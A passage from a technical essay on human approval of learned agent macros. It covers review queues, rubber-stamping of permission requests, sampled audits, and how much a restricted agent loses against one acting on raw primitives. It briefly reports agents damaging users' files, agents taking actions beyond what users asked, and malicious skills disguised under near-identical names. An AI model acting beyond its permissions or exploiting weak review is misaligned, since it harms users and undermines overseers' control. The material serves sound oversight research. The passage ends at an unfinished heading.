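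Some dependencies are harder to see because neither macro uses the other. Without "remove the plug", for example, the robot has no approved way to open the drain again after "plug the sink", so the reviewer should withdraw both together. A macro can also depend on another because its training or tests started from the other's end states. If a new version of the earlier macro ends somewhere else, the later macro's test results no longer show how it performs when the agent uses it. The approval record should list these handoffs as well as the macros that each macro uses.

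Replacing a macro can be less disruptive than removing it. A new version needs its own review, but the macros built on it can keep their approvals if it meets all of these conditions:

- It can start in every state where the old version could start.
- It ends only in states where the old version could end.
- It keeps the old version's guarantees along the way.
- It takes no longer and succeeds at least as often from every start state.

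If the new version fails any of these conditions, the macros built on it go back for approval. For example, requiring an open drain makes "flush the tap" safer but means it can start in fewer states, so a larger macro that includes it may now get stuck halfway.

Reviewers can do this only if they know which macros an agent has used and which versions of them. Xia and colleagues compared eight agent systems with their own reference design and found 15 responsibilities that a system met only partly or not clearly. Fourteen of them concerned evidence and feedback, the part of the design that records how agents use skills and feeds the results into revisions.

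Approval may also be withdrawn while the agent is running the macro. If the robot stops "flush the tap" immediately, it leaves the water running. Each approval should therefore specify how to stop the macro safely, and the reviewer should test that procedure before the macro enters the set.

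## Keeping review at pace with discovery

People have to review every new macro, and often every new version of an old one. A discovery algorithm can produce candidates faster with more computers, but reviewers can't speed up in the same way. If candidates arrive faster than people can judge them, the restricted agent has to wait to use macros that the algorithm has already found.

### A queue at the approval gate

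Suppose, for illustration, that discovery produces 200 candidates a week. Automatic tests reject 70 percent of them, which leaves 60. Removing candidates that do the same thing as another one leaves 30 for people to review.

If 30 candidates arrive each week and the reviewers complete 25 reviews, the backlog grows by 5 a week, or 260 in a year. A candidate that joins the end of the queue after a year waits more than ten weeks.

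A capacity of slightly more than 30 doesn't solve the problem, because candidates arrive unevenly and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest random queue, candidates arrive at random moments, review times vary at random, and a single reviewer takes the candidates in order. If $\lambda$ candidates arrive per week and the reviewer can complete $\mu$ reviews per week, the average time from arrival to decision is

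$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}\ \text{weeks}.$$

With 30 arrivals a week, this gives:

| Reviews possible per week | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows by 5 a week |
| 31 | 97% | 1 week | 30 |
| 35 | 86% | A fifth of a week | 6 |
| 40 | 75% | A tenth of a week | 3 |

At 31 reviews a week, the backlog shrinks by only one candidate a week. If ten extra candidates arrive by chance, clearing them takes about ten weeks, and more extras will probably arrive in the meantime. At 35 reviews a week, clearing the same surplus takes two weeks. The reviewer also can't save unused hours from a quiet week for a later busy one. This is why the wait rises so steeply near full capacity.

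The load is also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If the automatic tests reject 65 percent of candidates instead of 70, 35 a week reach the reviewer. If one review in five ends with a repaired version that needs another review, the original 30 candidates require $30/0.8 = 37.5$ reviews a week. Either change would overwhelm a reviewer who can complete 35 a week.

Approved macros add to the review load later because they may need to be reviewed again. If the reviewer approves half of the 30 candidates each week, the set contains 780 macros after a year. If each needs a new review once a year, because of a new version or new equipment, that adds 15 reviews a week. A review process with enough capacity in its first year may therefore fall behind in its second, even if discovery doesn't speed up.

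### Reviewing once or checking every use

Without a gate, a person could approve each use of a macro as it comes up. If a one-off review takes time $c$ and a check takes time $t$ per use, the review saves time after

$$n = \frac{c}{t}$$

uses. With an hour for the review and a minute for each check, the break-even point is 60 uses. If reviewers reject half of the candidates they see, each approved macro costs two hours of review, and the break-even point doubles to 120.

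Reviewing a macro saves effort only if the macro is used more than 60 times before a change makes a new review necessary. A robot that docks with its charger 20 times a day reaches that number in three days. A robot that opens a fire exit twice a year would take 30 years, so it makes more sense to keep asking a person, who can also see whether there is a fire.

Macros with the most expected uses per hour of review deserve review first. They are also the least practical to check at every use. At one minute per check, a macro that runs 1,000 times a day would need nearly 17 hours of checking a day. Some rare macros also belong near the front of the queue, because the agent can't wait for an answer when it needs them. A kitchen robot may have to put down a hot pan safely only a few times a year, but it shouldn't have to keep holding the pan while it waits for approval.

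An hour per review is a guess, and good measurements for robots are scarce. The median of 2.8 hours per skill in *MOTIO* includes programming, simulation and breaks, so it doesn't show how long the person spent reviewing.

### What happened to code review when output tripled

Skill libraries for language-model agents already face a similar problem. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *SoK*, a systematization of research on agentic skills, that "manual validation cannot keep pace with growing agent deployments". They don't measure how fast people review skills or how many skills await review. They instead cite a benchmark on the value of human work on skills, in which skills curated by people raised agents' average pass rate from 24.3 to 40.6 percent, while skills the agents wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 percentage points.

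Many systems avoid a queue for human review by admitting new skills without it. In a comparison by Badhe and colleagues, Voyager, an agent that plays *Minecraft*, admits skills after a unit test, AutoSkill relies on a model to judge them, and Skill0 admits them without checking them first.

The best measurements of human review capacity come from software companies, where developers submit each change as a pull request and a colleague normally reviews it before it enters the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

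Ten months later, output per active developer had roughly doubled. By a conservative estimate, AI use accounted for a 1.46-fold increase. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Measure | Before the rise | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
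| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

The share of pull requests that people approved without comment stayed at about half while the total tripled, so silent approvals also tripled. The number of pull requests with written comments grew only about 1.7 times, slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A written comment is an imperfect sign of careful reading, but by this measure the typical reviewer did about as much careful review as before and approved the rest with less scrutiny.

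He and colleagues also measured how long pull requests took from the first saved change to the merge. The 90th percentile, the time that only one pull request in ten exceeded, rose to a peak of about 66 hours and then fell. It fell because work bypassed human reviewers. For pull requests with written human comments, the 90th percentile rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114, and was still about 73 hours in 2026. These times include writing the code as well as reviewing it. In a separate comparison controlling for author, month and size, pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20 percent longer than others from the first human review to completion.

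The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and bug fixes were no more common than new features in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures miss incidents, unnoticed defects and code that is hard to maintain. The result is less reassuring for approving macros, because a developer can undo a faulty merge, while a robot running a faulty macro may do something irreversible, such as break a glass.

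Open-source projects seem to be different. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from coding agents are merged faster on average than those from people, perhaps because they are smaller in scope.

 

But a quick merge doesn't always mean that someone reviewed the code quickly. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests co-written by a person and an AI close without any explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that in leading open-source AI projects, code output rose while the number of human review comments per line fell.

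None of these reviewers was approving options. Someone reviewing a code change can read it and usually knows the project, but a reviewer has less to read in a trained network, so the same pressure could affect macro review sooner.

### Asking a person about every action

Frequent checks may also make people worse at checking. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, argues that if an agent's skills are unverified, a person has to approve every action that the system can't undo, such as sending an email or making a payment. With enough of these requests, the person starts approving everything, which is known as rubber-stamping. Metere's remedy is to verify skills before the agent uses them and save human attention for whatever remains unverified. Each skill carries one of four levels:

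| Level | Basis | When the system may stop to ask a person |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | Every irreversible action |
| Declared | A trusted signer examined the skill and vouches for a list of permitted effects | Irreversible actions outside the list |
| Tested | The skill also passed runs with agents that try to cause damage | Irreversible actions outside the list |
| Formal | Software has proved that the skill stays within its list | Irreversible actions outside the list |

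The level applies to a frozen version, and the agent can't raise it during a session. This closely resembles an approval gate for macros and has the same bottleneck, because a signer still has to examine each skill before it can leave the lowest level.

Metere works for Enclawed, LLC, and bases the scheme on a software framework called enclawed, so he may have a commercial interest in the argument. He tested part of the design in 27,000 simulated runs, in which a program compared the system's log of approved actions with the actual changes to a set of files. The program caught every fault he had planted and raised no false alarms. But software also approved all the actions in those runs, so the test provides no evidence that people rubber-stamp requests, or that they judge better when they see fewer of them.

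Better evidence of rubber-stamping comes from elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and testers approved it 86.4 percent of the time. They blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

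The automatic check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the automatic check allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of blocked commands only slightly, from 89.0 percent with the automatic check alone to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic sells the product and published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects. Still, other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of file damage by agents and traces 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the agent's request did not make clear what the command would do.

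Fewer requests may not be enough to restore reviewers' attention, since Anthropic's testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested standing rules with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

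The rules reduced the number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9 per person. But the total time was not reliably lower once Yan included the time spent setting the rules, and the share of unwanted behaviour blocked was about 20 percentage points lower in this group. The participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

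A frozen macro with a test record is much narrower than a category such as "spend money", so reviewers at a gate might be more willing to give a firm answer. But the experiment shows how a gate could fail to save any work. If reviewers can answer "ask me each time" whenever they are unsure, the approved set could fill with macros that still need a check at every use.

What people review may matter more than how often they review. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of requests for single actions but reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes. This suggests that people engage more with a whole plan than with one command, and a macro is closer to a plan. But most single actions are probably harmless, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figures don't measure how well people detect danger.

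### Reviewing more with the same people

The simplest way to shorten the review queue is to submit fewer, more general candidates, such as the Taxi game's "go to passenger and pickup", which covers every waiting place. A general macro still needs tests from every kind of starting state, but a simulator can run those, and the reviewer reads one review sheet instead of several. However, more depends on each decision. If a reviewer later withdraws the macro because it fails at one waiting place, the agent can't pick up passengers anywhere.

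A smaller library may even work better for language-model agents. In the benchmark that Jiang and colleagues cite, skills with two or three modules raised the pass rate by 18.6 percentage points, while larger collections raised it by only 5.9. These results come from a single benchmark that had not been peer reviewed and that tested written guidance for language models, so they may not apply to a robot's options.

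Reviewers can also rank candidates by expected use. Suppose a week produces 30 candidates, and the agent would use ten of them 100 times each and the other 20 three times each. If reviewers have time for only 25, skipping five of the rarely used candidates loses 15 of 1,060 uses, or 1.4 percent. Skipping five at random would lose about 17 percent on average. Expected use is hard to forecast for a macro that would let the agent do something new, because the agent's past behaviour is little guide. A strict ranking can also leave rarely used but important macros in the queue forever, so reviewers could reserve a few places each week for the oldest candidates and for emergency procedures.

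Some software developers already use AI to direct their attention in this way. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25 percent of respondents used it to decide which changes to focus on, and 13 percent to choose between pull requests. The results do not support the idea that using AI for review solves the problem of growing review volume.

Reviewers can assess similar candidates as a family. If the eight doorway options in the four-room grid share the same design, a reviewer might spend an hour on the first and 15 minutes on each of the others, or 2.75 hours instead of eight. However, the reviewer might overlook an option that differs from the rest. Names and descriptions are a poor basis for grouping. Jiang and colleagues report that researchers found 1,184 malicious skills in an attack on ClawHub, a public registry of agent skills, and that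 some were copies of popular skills under almost identical names. A reviewer who grouped skills by name could have approved the copies along with the originals. Grouping macros by their recorded effects and testing each member separately is safer, even if a person examines only the differences.

Reviewers can also match the depth of a review to the risk. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some single actions, allows others automatically and sends the rest to a person, based on whether the action can be undone and how much damage it could do. The same idea works for macros. If 20 of the 30 weekly candidates are low-risk and take 15 minutes each, eight take an hour each and two take four hours each, the total is 21 hours. A team with 25 hours a week could keep up, but it would fall behind if every review took an hour.

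This saving depends on putting candidates in the right tier. Yan tested a language model that sorts software tools by their consequences. It agreed with people about the main type of action 90 percent of the time on 100 unseen tools, including deliberately difficult ones. At a similar error rate, about three of the 30 candidates would land in the wrong tier each week. Doubtful cases should go up a tier, because reviewing a harmless macro in the top tier wastes a few hours, whereas a dangerous macro in the bottom tier would get the shortest review.

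Jiang and colleagues suggest that a skill could earn more freedom by behaving reliably under supervision, and lose it after a single safety violation. This works only if supervisors actually check what the skill does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. A macro approved 200 times may never have been carefully checked, so promotion should depend on recorded outcomes.

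### Auditing a sample

The largest saving comes from letting a model judge make most of the decisions while people audit a sample. Model judges have blind spots, so the audit has to estimate how many bad macros they let through. Suppose a judge approves 1,000 macros in a year, and people examine 100 of them, chosen at random. If they find nothing wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit of

$$\frac{3}{100} = 3\ \text{percent}$$

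for the share of bad macros, with 95 percent confidence. At an hour each, the audit takes 100 hours instead of 1,000. But a limit of 3 percent still allows for about 30 bad macros in the set, and any particular one of them has a 90 percent chance of not being in the sample.

Random auditing therefore suits low-risk macros, where a few mistakes are tolerable. A person should still review every macro that could cause serious or permanent harm. There should also be a plan for the approved macros that the auditors did not examine, in case the audit goes badly. For example, the plan could be to suspend everything that the judge approved on similar grounds.

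The calculation assumes that auditors recognize every bad macro. If they notice only half of them, a clean audit of 100 macros sets a limit of 6 percent. If they caught only about 17 percent, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands at the start of a session, the limit would be about 18 percent. Auditors who spend an hour with a review sheet should catch more than testers who glance at a command. To check, an engineer can plant macros with known faults among the candidates, as Anthropic did with commands, and count how many the auditors find. Planted macros take up review time, and the engineer has to make sure that none of them can reach the agent.

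Bodkin and colleagues propose a different kind of audit for AI research, which tests whether people understand the work they are responsible for. An independent auditor selects a piece of work, and the people responsible for it have to explain it without help from an AI. If they can't, development of that work stops until they can, and repeated failures have wider consequences. At an approval gate, an auditor could pick a recently approved macro and ask its reviewer where it may start, what it changes while running and how to stop it safely. A reviewer who had approved it without reading the sheet would have trouble answering. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to make people more careful, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automated advice.

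## Measuring whether the approved set catches up with raw primitives

The measurement compares an agent limited to approved macros with one that can choose any primitive action at every step. If the unrestricted agent scores higher, the reason matters, because hiring more reviewers would remove only some of the possible causes.

### Three parts of the gap

The restricted agent may lack a useful behaviour because no discovered macro can produce it, or because a macro that can is still waiting for review. Learning speed also affects the gap between the agents, often in the restricted agent's favour. With only a few macros to choose from, it may get close to its best performance while the agent using raw primitives is still exploring.

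These three parts add up exactly. Let $J_P$ and $J_A$ be the scores that the raw-primitive agent and the restricted agent have reached after the same amount of training. Let $J^*_P$ and $J^*_A$ be the best scores possible with the actions each one has. Finally, let $J^*_D$ be the best score possible if reviewers had cleared the whole queue and admitted everything that passed. Then

$$J_P - J_A = \underbrace{(J^*_P - J^*_D)}_{\text{missing}} + \underbrace{(J^*_D - J^*_A)}_{\text{waiting}} - \underbrace{\bigl[(J^*_P - J_P) - (J^*_A - J_A)\bigr]}_{\text{learning advantage}}.$$

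As an illustration, take best possible scores of 100 with primitives, 90 with a cleared queue and 80 with the current approved set:

| Training time | Raw-primitive agent | Restricted agent | Missing | Waiting | Learning advantage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 70 | 78 | 10 | 10 | 28 | −8 |
| A month | 98 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 18 |

The restricted agent leads by 8 points after a day and trails by 18 after a month, although nobody has changed the approved set. A single measurement could therefore show either agent ahead, depending on when it was taken.

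More reviewers would reduce only the part of the gap caused by candidates waiting for review. An engineer can estimate that part by letting a copy of the agent use every queued candidate in a simulator. The estimate will be too high if some of those candidates later fail review.

The approved set also leaves out behaviour that reviewers have rejected. If the raw-primitive agent scores higher because it takes a shortcut across a wet floor, reviewers want that part of the gap to remain. A comparison should therefore report the number of forbidden events as well as the score.

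### What a fixed set of macros can lose

Macros are made of primitive actions, so an agent using primitives can do anything that an agent using macros can. In a Markov decision process, the future depends only on the current state and the actions taken from there, so some policy that picks one primitive action for each state is at least as good as any other way of acting. An agent restricted to the approved set can at best match that policy, but it can still beat a raw-primitive agent that hasn't found the policy yet.

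A fixed set of macros may exclude the best policy. Consider a robot that gets a reward of 1 for reaching a shelf seven steps away. It has no approved macro that goes straight there, but it can go to its charger and from the charger to the shelf, which takes 11 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two routes are worth

$$0.9^{6} = 0.53 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9^{10} = 0.35,$$

so the robot loses 34 percent of the value. The percentage depends heavily on the discount factor. At 0.99 the same detour costs 4 percent, so a report of the gap should give the extra steps too. If no approved macro ends at the shelf, the robot loses everything, and further training of the policy over options won't help.

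*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* requires an abstraction to preserve near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to learn, and reduce planning or learning time. The first requirement corresponds to the missing part of the gap and the third to the learning advantage, but none of them covers time spent waiting for a person.

It is possible to limit the loss without finding the best policy itself. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best possible value of state $s$ with primitives. Let $Q^*(s,o)$ be the value of running macro $o$ from $s$ and then acting as well as possible with primitives. Suppose that in every state where the restricted agent has to choose, some approved macro satisfies

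$$Q^*(s,o) \ge V^*(s) - \varepsilon,$$

and that every macro lasts at least $k$ steps. An agent that always picks such a macro loses at most $\varepsilon$ on its first choice. Whatever it loses later counts for at most $\gamma^k$ as much, because at least $k$ steps have passed. If $L$ is the largest total loss from any of these states, then $L \le \varepsilon + \gamma^k L$, and so

$$L \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1 - \gamma^{k}}.$$

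With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 0.10 for macros that may last only one step and 0.024 for macros that last at least five. Longer macros give a tighter limit because the agent makes fewer choices, provided each macro is still within 0.01 of the best. That condition is harder to meet with long macros, which have more time to go the wrong way. The trip to the charger misses it by a wide margin, because that one choice is 0.18 worse than the best.

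Checking the condition for every state would be impossible in a large environment. One chapter of *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* studies state abstractions, which group states together, paired with sets of options that suit the groups, with the aim of preserving value. The limit above also holds for an agent that sees only which group it is in, as long as one macro per group is good enough from every state in the group. In the four-room grid, the rooms can be the groups if the goal is far away, because leaving by the right doorway is good from nearly every cell. If the goal is inside the room, the group is too coarse, and no doorway option is good enough.

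Options don't always speed up learning. An agent that chooses at random among four primitive actions finds a task's three-step solution on one try in 64. Adding eight options that don't help lowers its chance to one in 1,728, which is 27 times worse. Machado and colleagues found that adding only a few eigenoptions also slowed exploration. Removing primitives helps only if the remaining macros lead to useful states.

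### A test with three action sets

A fair test runs the same learning algorithm on the same tasks with three action sets: primitives only, primitives plus options, and approved options only. If the agent with the mixed set beats the one with primitives only, the options are useful. If it also beats the agent with approved options only, the difference is how much the restriction reduces performance. A study without the mixed set can't separate these two effects, because the gain from the options and the loss from the restriction may cancel out.

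The agent with options and the primitives-only agent have to get equal experience and equal computing. A study should count experience in primitive steps, including those spent discovering options, so an option lasting seven steps counts as seven. If an algorithm used a million steps to find its options, the primitives-only agent should get a million extra steps of practice. When the options serve 20 tasks, the engineer can divide the million steps among them and add 50,000 to each. Computing should include the simulated runs used to test candidates. The hours people spend on review have no counterpart in the primitives-only condition, so a study has to report them separately.

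Neither the discovery algorithm nor the reviewers should have seen the test tasks. Otherwise reviewers could approve exactly the macros the test needs, and coverage would look much better than it will be in use. The study should also report scores throughout training.

Small differences take many episodes to detect. A study needs about 1,100 independent episodes per action set to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in success from 80 to 75 percent, with the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate. Fang and colleagues paid $1.33 per episode for their best robot agent, and at that rate testing each set would cost about $1,460.

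Sutton and colleagues compared all three action sets in 1999, but used hand-built doorway options in a small grid. Subramanian and colleagues used options that people had proposed and demonstrated, which makes them closer to an approved set. With those options, their agent earned almost as much reward as with primitives in Pac-Man, but clearly less in Taxi. However, the study didn't test options and primitives together, and people chose the options for convenience and speed, not safety. Lintunen and Machado compared Wayfarer with a version that had only primitives, but not with one that had only options. None of these studies had people review learned options and then measured an agent limited to the approved ones.

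### Robots that start with a skill library

*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence about the value of a library. In this study, language models write robot programs for five simulated tasks: hanging a wrench on a hook, dropping syringes into a disposal box, meshing a gear, inserting a USB-C plug and routing a cable. The model writes a program, a simulator runs it on four training layouts, and the model reads a report and revises the program. The study measures success on ten other layouts.

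The library has two parts. The general skills cover things like locating an object, planning a grasp and carrying something to a destination. The expert skills are scripts taken from programs that people wrote for these particular tasks, without the instructions that connect the scripts. In the main comparison, every model had both parts, with five runs per task and two rounds of revision:

| Program written by | First version | After two revisions | New code in the first version |
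|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 77% | 18% |
| Opus 5 | 45% | 74% | 24% |
| Fable 5.1 | 44% | 64% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 48% | 4–7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 45% | 46% | 4–7% |
| People | 82% | – | – |

Two further sets of runs with Opus 5 ended at 74 and 81 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that expert skills limit weaker models, while stronger models build on them. The models that improved little mostly recombined what was in the library, while those that improved most also wrote new code where the library was inadequate.

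If this is right, a rule that allowed only approved skills would hurt the strongest models the most. However, the study doesn't establish that new code caused the improvement, because a better model may both write more code and find faults more easily. Some cases also don't fit the pattern. For example, GPT-6 Sol rose from 33 to 53 percent with small edits, and all of its gain came from the USB-C task.

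The row for human-written programs is the best hint of what a restricted agent might achieve. Their behaviour is fixed, yet no model's average passed their 82 percent. On cable routing, though, every model ended at 72 percent or more, while the human program reached 47. A person wrote each program for the task it would face, so nothing was missing from the start. The human figures also come from the benchmark itself, not from the same set of runs as the models' figures.

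Chen and colleagues also ran Opus 5 without the expert skills. With general skills alone, its first programs succeeded 3 percent of the time, and the versions chosen after up to five revisions succeeded 52 percent of the time. With both kinds of skill, it went from 45 to 74 percent in two revisions. The expert skills clearly gave it a better start. The final scores are harder to compare because of the different number of revisions, and they vary a great deal by task:

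| Task | General skills, up to five revisions | General and expert skills, two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Hang a wrench | 90% | 60% |
| Drop syringes into a box | 50% | 35% |
| Mesh a gear | 70% | 100% |
| Insert a USB-C plug | 20% | 100% |
| Route a cable | 27% | 73% |

Most of the larger library's advantage came from the plug and the cable, where the human scripts contained a lot of specialised work. For the wrench, the expert part contained only one short script, so the two libraries were almost the same and the extra revisions probably mattered more.

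A third version of the study also removed the general skills, leaving 70 to 78 tools. An agent with these tools is still far from a raw-primitive agent, because one call can detect an object, outline it in an image or propose a grasp. Even so, in every test episode, the programs for cable routing failed to pick out the cable.

None of these conditions limited the agent to the library. It could copy a skill, change it and add code of its own, and no person approved the result before the next run. The study therefore measures how useful a library is as starting material. It doesn't show whether approval would have caught unsafe code or how much the agent would have lost by waiting for it.

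The study used a static check to screen each revised program before it ran and reject tools that were not on a list. The check rejected 9 percent of first proposals, always because the program would have worked out a tool's name while running, and one round of repair fixed every case. Enforcing a list this way seems practical for the missing condition, but the list would have to be much narrower, because the study's list included commands that move the arm to any position.

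The other lesson is that the number of separately written programs matters most for sample size. On the plug task, 84 percent of the final programs succeeded on all ten test layouts or on none, so ten episodes with one program give little more information than one episode. With five runs per task, the results can vary widely. One set of Opus 5 runs averaged 25 percent on the wrench task before revision, with a standard deviation of 43 points.

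### Curated and self-written skills

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested written skills on a wider range of work, from finance to cybersecurity. A skill here is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts or examples, that an agent can open while it works. The current version has 87 tasks, each with a program that checks the answer. The researchers ran 18 combinations of a language model and the software around it, three times per task, with and without skills that experts had prepared.

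Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with specialised procedures that rarely appeared in the models' training data.

On three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills first and then solve the task with them:

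| Model | Change with curated skills | Change with self-written skills |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

The run records point to several causes. Sometimes agents never opened the skills they had written, or writing them took effort the agents needed for the task. In other cases, agents confidently followed a mistake in a skill.

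On an earlier version of the benchmark, the drop was only 1.3 points. Both the tasks and the models have changed since then, so the difference doesn't show that newer agents write worse skills. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compared the current task set with an earlier one of 86 tasks and found 79 in common, some of them with altered instructions, skills or environments. It warns that scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

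Curated skills can also hurt performance. Jiang and colleagues report that, in the earlier version, 16 of 84 tasks had lower pass rates with skills. The worst drop was 39.3 points, on a task where the model already did well and the skills added conflicting guidance. An agent that can ignore a bad skill can limit the damage, but one restricted to the approved set may have nothing else to use.

The benchmark's design favours skills in two ways. Each task comes with skills for its own class of problem, so the agent never faces work that the library doesn't cover. The researchers also rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Rejecting them is sensible for comparing skills, but it means the 16.6-point gain probably overstates what a library would add to randomly chosen work.

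Maintainers spent at least 30 minutes reviewing each submission that passed the automatic checks. They looked for realistic tasks and for skills that did not give away the answer, so "curated" doesn't mean approved for safety. The results support human work on a library, and they suggest that skills an agent writes before trying a task are poor candidates. They don't show how much an agent would lose if it had only the library, because the agent kept all its usual tools in every condition.

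### How much demand a short list can cover

Coverage, the share of steps in the agent's tasks that some approved macro can carry out, depends on how evenly the demand is spread. If a few macros account for most of the work, a short list is enough. Zipf's law is a common model of uneven demand. It makes demand for the macro at rank $r$ proportional to $1/r^{s}$, so with an exponent $s$ of 1, the tenth most popular macro gets a tenth of the demand for the first. If the tasks call for $N$ distinct macros and reviewers have approved the $n$ most popular, coverage is

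$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{n} r^{-s}}{\sum_{r=1}^{N} r^{-s}}.$$

With $N = 10{,}000$, this gives:

| Approved macros | Exponent | Steps covered | Five-step tasks fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 53% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 76% | 26% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 93% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 98% | 92% |

The last column assumes that each task consists of five steps drawn independently from the demand, so a set that covers 76 percent of steps would complete only $0.765^5 = 0.26$, or about a quarter, of the tasks. Real steps are not independent, because tasks that need one rare macro often need others too. If all the uncovered steps fell in the same tasks, the set would complete 76 percent of the tasks.

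This affects the order in which people should review candidates. Ranking by popularity gives the highest coverage of steps, but five macros that together complete a common task may be more useful than five slightly more popular ones that each leave a task unfinished. A reviewer could start with candidates that supply the last macro a task needs.

Coverage grows slowly when the exponent is 1. Each doubling of the approved set adds about 7 percentage points, whether the set grows from 100 to 200 macros or from 1,000 to 2,000. To complete 90 percent of five-step tasks, reviewers would have to approve about 8,200 of the 10,000 macros. Approving macros in random order would be far worse, since 1,000 random macros cover only 10 percent of steps on average.

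The exponent is the crucial unknown, and an operator can estimate it from records of what the agent tries to do. Demand may be very concentrated for a robot that runs the same delivery round every day, but it probably isn't for a general assistant. Li and colleagues counted about two million published skills for language-model agents. Many must overlap, but 10,000 distinct macros could still be a low figure for such an agent.

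An agent can sometimes complete an uncovered step by a slower approved route. If such a route is always available and keeps 66 percent of the value, as in the shelf example, 76 percent coverage preserves about 92 percent of the value of single-step tasks. If there is no other route, it preserves 76 percent.

### A competitor that also improves

The raw-primitive agent keeps improving while people review macros. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RAX, a coding agent that writes robot control programs without action primitives designed by people. It tries a task, examines what went wrong, revises its program, and saves successful programs for use in later tasks. Its performance rose steadily as it explored more. On five simulated benchmarks, it beat the strongest earlier systems by 7.9 to 53.4 points.

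Those earlier systems had mostly learned from demonstrations, and none was limited to approved behaviour, so the margins don't measure how much performance is lost by requiring approval. But RAX shows how the performance an approved set has to match can change. It also builds a library, and programs that succeed without supervision enter it without a reviewer having to see them first.

Revision can also be much faster than review. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Opus 5 typically took about eight minutes to edit a program, although the simulated runs before and after took longer. The success rate rose from 45 percent to 64 percent after one revision and 74 percent after two. If each revision had to wait a week for approval, the restricted version would stay at 45 percent for the first week and 64 percent for the second.

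The coverage model can include such a competitor. Assume that reviewers approve 780 macros a year, the most popular first, and that demand follows Zipf's law with an exponent of 1. In one case, demand stays at 10,000 distinct macros. In the other, the competitor keeps finding new things to do and customers come to expect them, so the number of distinct macros in demand grows by 50% a year, with the new ones ranked as the least popular.

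| Year | Approved macros | Coverage with fixed demand | Coverage with growing demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 1,560 | 81% | 78% |
| 3 | 2,340 | 85% | 79% |
| 4 | 3,120 | 88% | 78% |
| 5 | 3,900 | 90% | 78% |

With growing demand, coverage stops rising after the third year and falls to 71 percent by the tenth. Reviewers approve the same number of macros each year, which can't keep up with demand that grows by a constant percentage. If the approved set also grew by half each year, coverage would slowly rise. The table is optimistic in that it leaves out the time needed to review old macros again.

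New behaviour could also enter near the top of the list. If customers start wanting something that makes up 10 percent of demand, the restricted agent cannot meet that demand until somebody approves a suitable macro. In that case the length of the queue matters more than the size of the approved set.

### Between approved macros and full freedom

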